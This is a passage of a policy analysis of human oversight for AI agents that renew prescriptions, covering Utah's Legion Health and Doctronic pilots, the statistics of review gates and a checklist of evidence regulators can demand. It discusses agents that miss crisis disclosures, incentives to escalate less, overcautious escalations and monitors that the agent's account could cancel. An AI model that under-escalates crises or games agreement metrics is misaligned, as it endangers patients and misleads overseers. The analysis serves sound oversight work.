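| Nobody on duty can accept alarms | Agent off | A named clinician is on duty |
| A miss has a cause that could affect other patients | Agent off, and staff search recent sessions | The full retest succeeds |
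| The supplier has changed the model unannounced | Approved version restored, or agent off | The full retest succeeds |
| More than 5% of a week's alarms wait over ten minutes | Agent off at the affected hours | The clinic adds staff or reduces traffic |

Any clinician on duty should be able to switch the agent off, but only the clinical lead should switch it on again. While it is off, patients see the plain refill form, and staff keep working through the alarms already raised.

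Utah has a comparable rule for its care pathway pilots, in which AI treats mild acne or guides physical therapy. After a critical system failure, a data breach or a severe adverse event, the company must tell the state within 24 hours, pause the autonomous part and go back to having physicians review every case.

### Utah's agreement with Legion Health

The same office has agreed to let Legion Health's agent renew psychiatric prescriptions, with less human review as the agent passes numerical gates. According to Pennic (2026), in *Legion Health Raises $17M to Expand AI-Native Psychiatric Care and Northstar Platform*, patients must opt in, verify their identity with a government document and a selfie, and answer safety questions. TechRepublic's account of the full agreement lists what the agent must escalate:

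- signs of suicidality or self-harm
- signs of mania or hypomania
- changes related to pregnancy
- severe adverse effects or worsening symptoms
- a mismatch in identity or prescription

Pennic adds loss of efficacy. Patients can ask for a human at any time, and pharmacists can escalate too.

The response time is less clear. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care* promises "immediate review by a licensed clinician" for any risk, including suicidality. TechRepublic reports that urgent reviews should reach a provider queue within 24 business hours. If that means eight-hour office days, a disclosure at ten on a Friday evening could reach the queue on Wednesday afternoon. If it means 24 hours excluding the weekend, the disclosure could arrive on Monday evening. Legion may well respond much faster in practice, and the office's FAQ says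 patients in any active pilot can request a free consultation with a physician at any hour. But a patient in crisis may not ask, and a clinician still has to take over the case after it reaches the queue.

The gates come from a summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. In the first stage, a clinician reviews each of 250 requests before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and agreement with the agent must exceed 98%. In the second, clinicians review 1,000 requests after the prescriptions have been sent, and agreement must exceed 99%. Monthly random audits follow, covering 5% to 10% of cases according to Pennic. The 1% crisis rate in the table is an assumption for illustration.

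| Gate | Disagreements allowed | Expected crises | Crises the agent could miss and still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 requests, above 98% | 4 | 2.5 | All, if there are no more than four |
| 1,000 requests, above 99% | 9 | 10 | 9 of 10 |

If the 250 requests included three crises, an agent that missed all three and got every other request right would score 98.8% and pass the first gate. There is also about an 8% chance that the 250 requests contain no crisis. Even a perfect result is weak evidence, because handling three out of three crises correctly is compatible with a miss rate of up to 63%, and ten out of ten with a rate of up to 26%. A later monthly audit of 100 cases would contain about one crisis.

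Clinicians' agreement with the agent may not measure whether it escalates correctly. A clinician can reasonably agree that an antidepressant should be renewed for a patient who also needs a call tonight. And a clinician who reads only what the agent recorded will agree with it when it leaves out a patient's disclosure, because they can't see the omission.

Utah's gates are mainly a check on renewals, and during the first stage a clinician does protect patients by reading every case before the drug goes out. The second stage removes that protection, even though passing the gate before it provides almost no evidence about how the system handles crises.

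A high agreement target could also discourage escalation. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* reports that in the first five months of the Doctronic pilot, physicians agreed with 69% of the AI's escalations and judged the other 31% overly cautious. Fierce Healthcare cautions that the sample was small and that the data came from Doctronic's own physicians. If Legion's agreement rate counts overcautious escalations as disagreements, Legion would fail the first gate with five of them, and at Doctronic's rate about 16 escalations would produce five. That would conflict with Utah's stated policy, under which companies must treat escalation as the tool working correctly and should gain nothing by escalating less. The agreement rate therefore needs to exclude overcautious escalations.

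Physicians also sometimes disagree with one another. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical licensing board, reports that reviewers agreed with Doctronic's AI as often as with each other. If Legion's reviewers disagree with each other on more than 2% of cases, Legion's agent could fail the gate without being worse than a physician.

The care pathway pilots have a better criterion because companies can apply to reduce review only after reaching at least 95% agreement and missing no "hard stops", the conditions that must send a case to a human. For Legion, a rule against any missed crisis would remove the absurd result in the table, but three crises would still be too few to test it. The state could also require Legion to pass a separate test with 300 clinician-written disclosures, scored by whether a clinician received each alert in time. Legion's monthly reports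 already cover renewals, agreement rates, complaints and adverse outcomes, and the state could require them to include the number of suicidality escalations and how long it took for someone to speak to each patient.

The pilot has no results yet. Constantin (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah*, that the company planned to launch the pilot by the end of the year.

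### Evidence to demand

How many missed crises are acceptable depends partly on what the agent replaces. An escalation path that misses one in five indirect remarks is worse than having nurses phone every patient, but probably better than a web form with no questions about crisis. The buyer or regulator should set the limit before seeing the results, and ask for the evidence below.

| Subject | Evidence to demand | Not enough |
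|---|---|---|
| Missed crises | End-to-end miss rate with its upper limit, the number of independent disclosures, and separate results for oblique ones | The detector's accuracy |
| Attacks | Paired tests for each route, with testers who adapt | A list of blocked attacks |
| False alarms | Rate per session on similar patients, and the staff hours needed | Positive predictive value from another service |
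| Independence | What the detector reads, what it shares with the agent, and proof that the agent's account can't cancel an alarm | "A second AI checks every chat" |
| Faults | Dated results for each fault test, including an alert that the service accepts and loses | A supplier's uptime figure |
| Handoff | Time from message to conversation with a clinician, including the slowest cases, nights and weekends | Median time to review |
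| Staffing | The rota, and what the agent does when nobody is on duty | A crisis number on the screen |
| Live audit | How reviewers chose unflagged sessions, how many they read, and how many were crises | "No misses in 600 sessions" |
| Changes | A log of versions with the retest for each | One test before launch |
| Incidents | Causes, repairs, and written conditions for switching off | "No serious incidents reported" |
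| Privacy | Who reads conversations, how long copies last, and which uses the contracts forbid | "All data are de-identified" |
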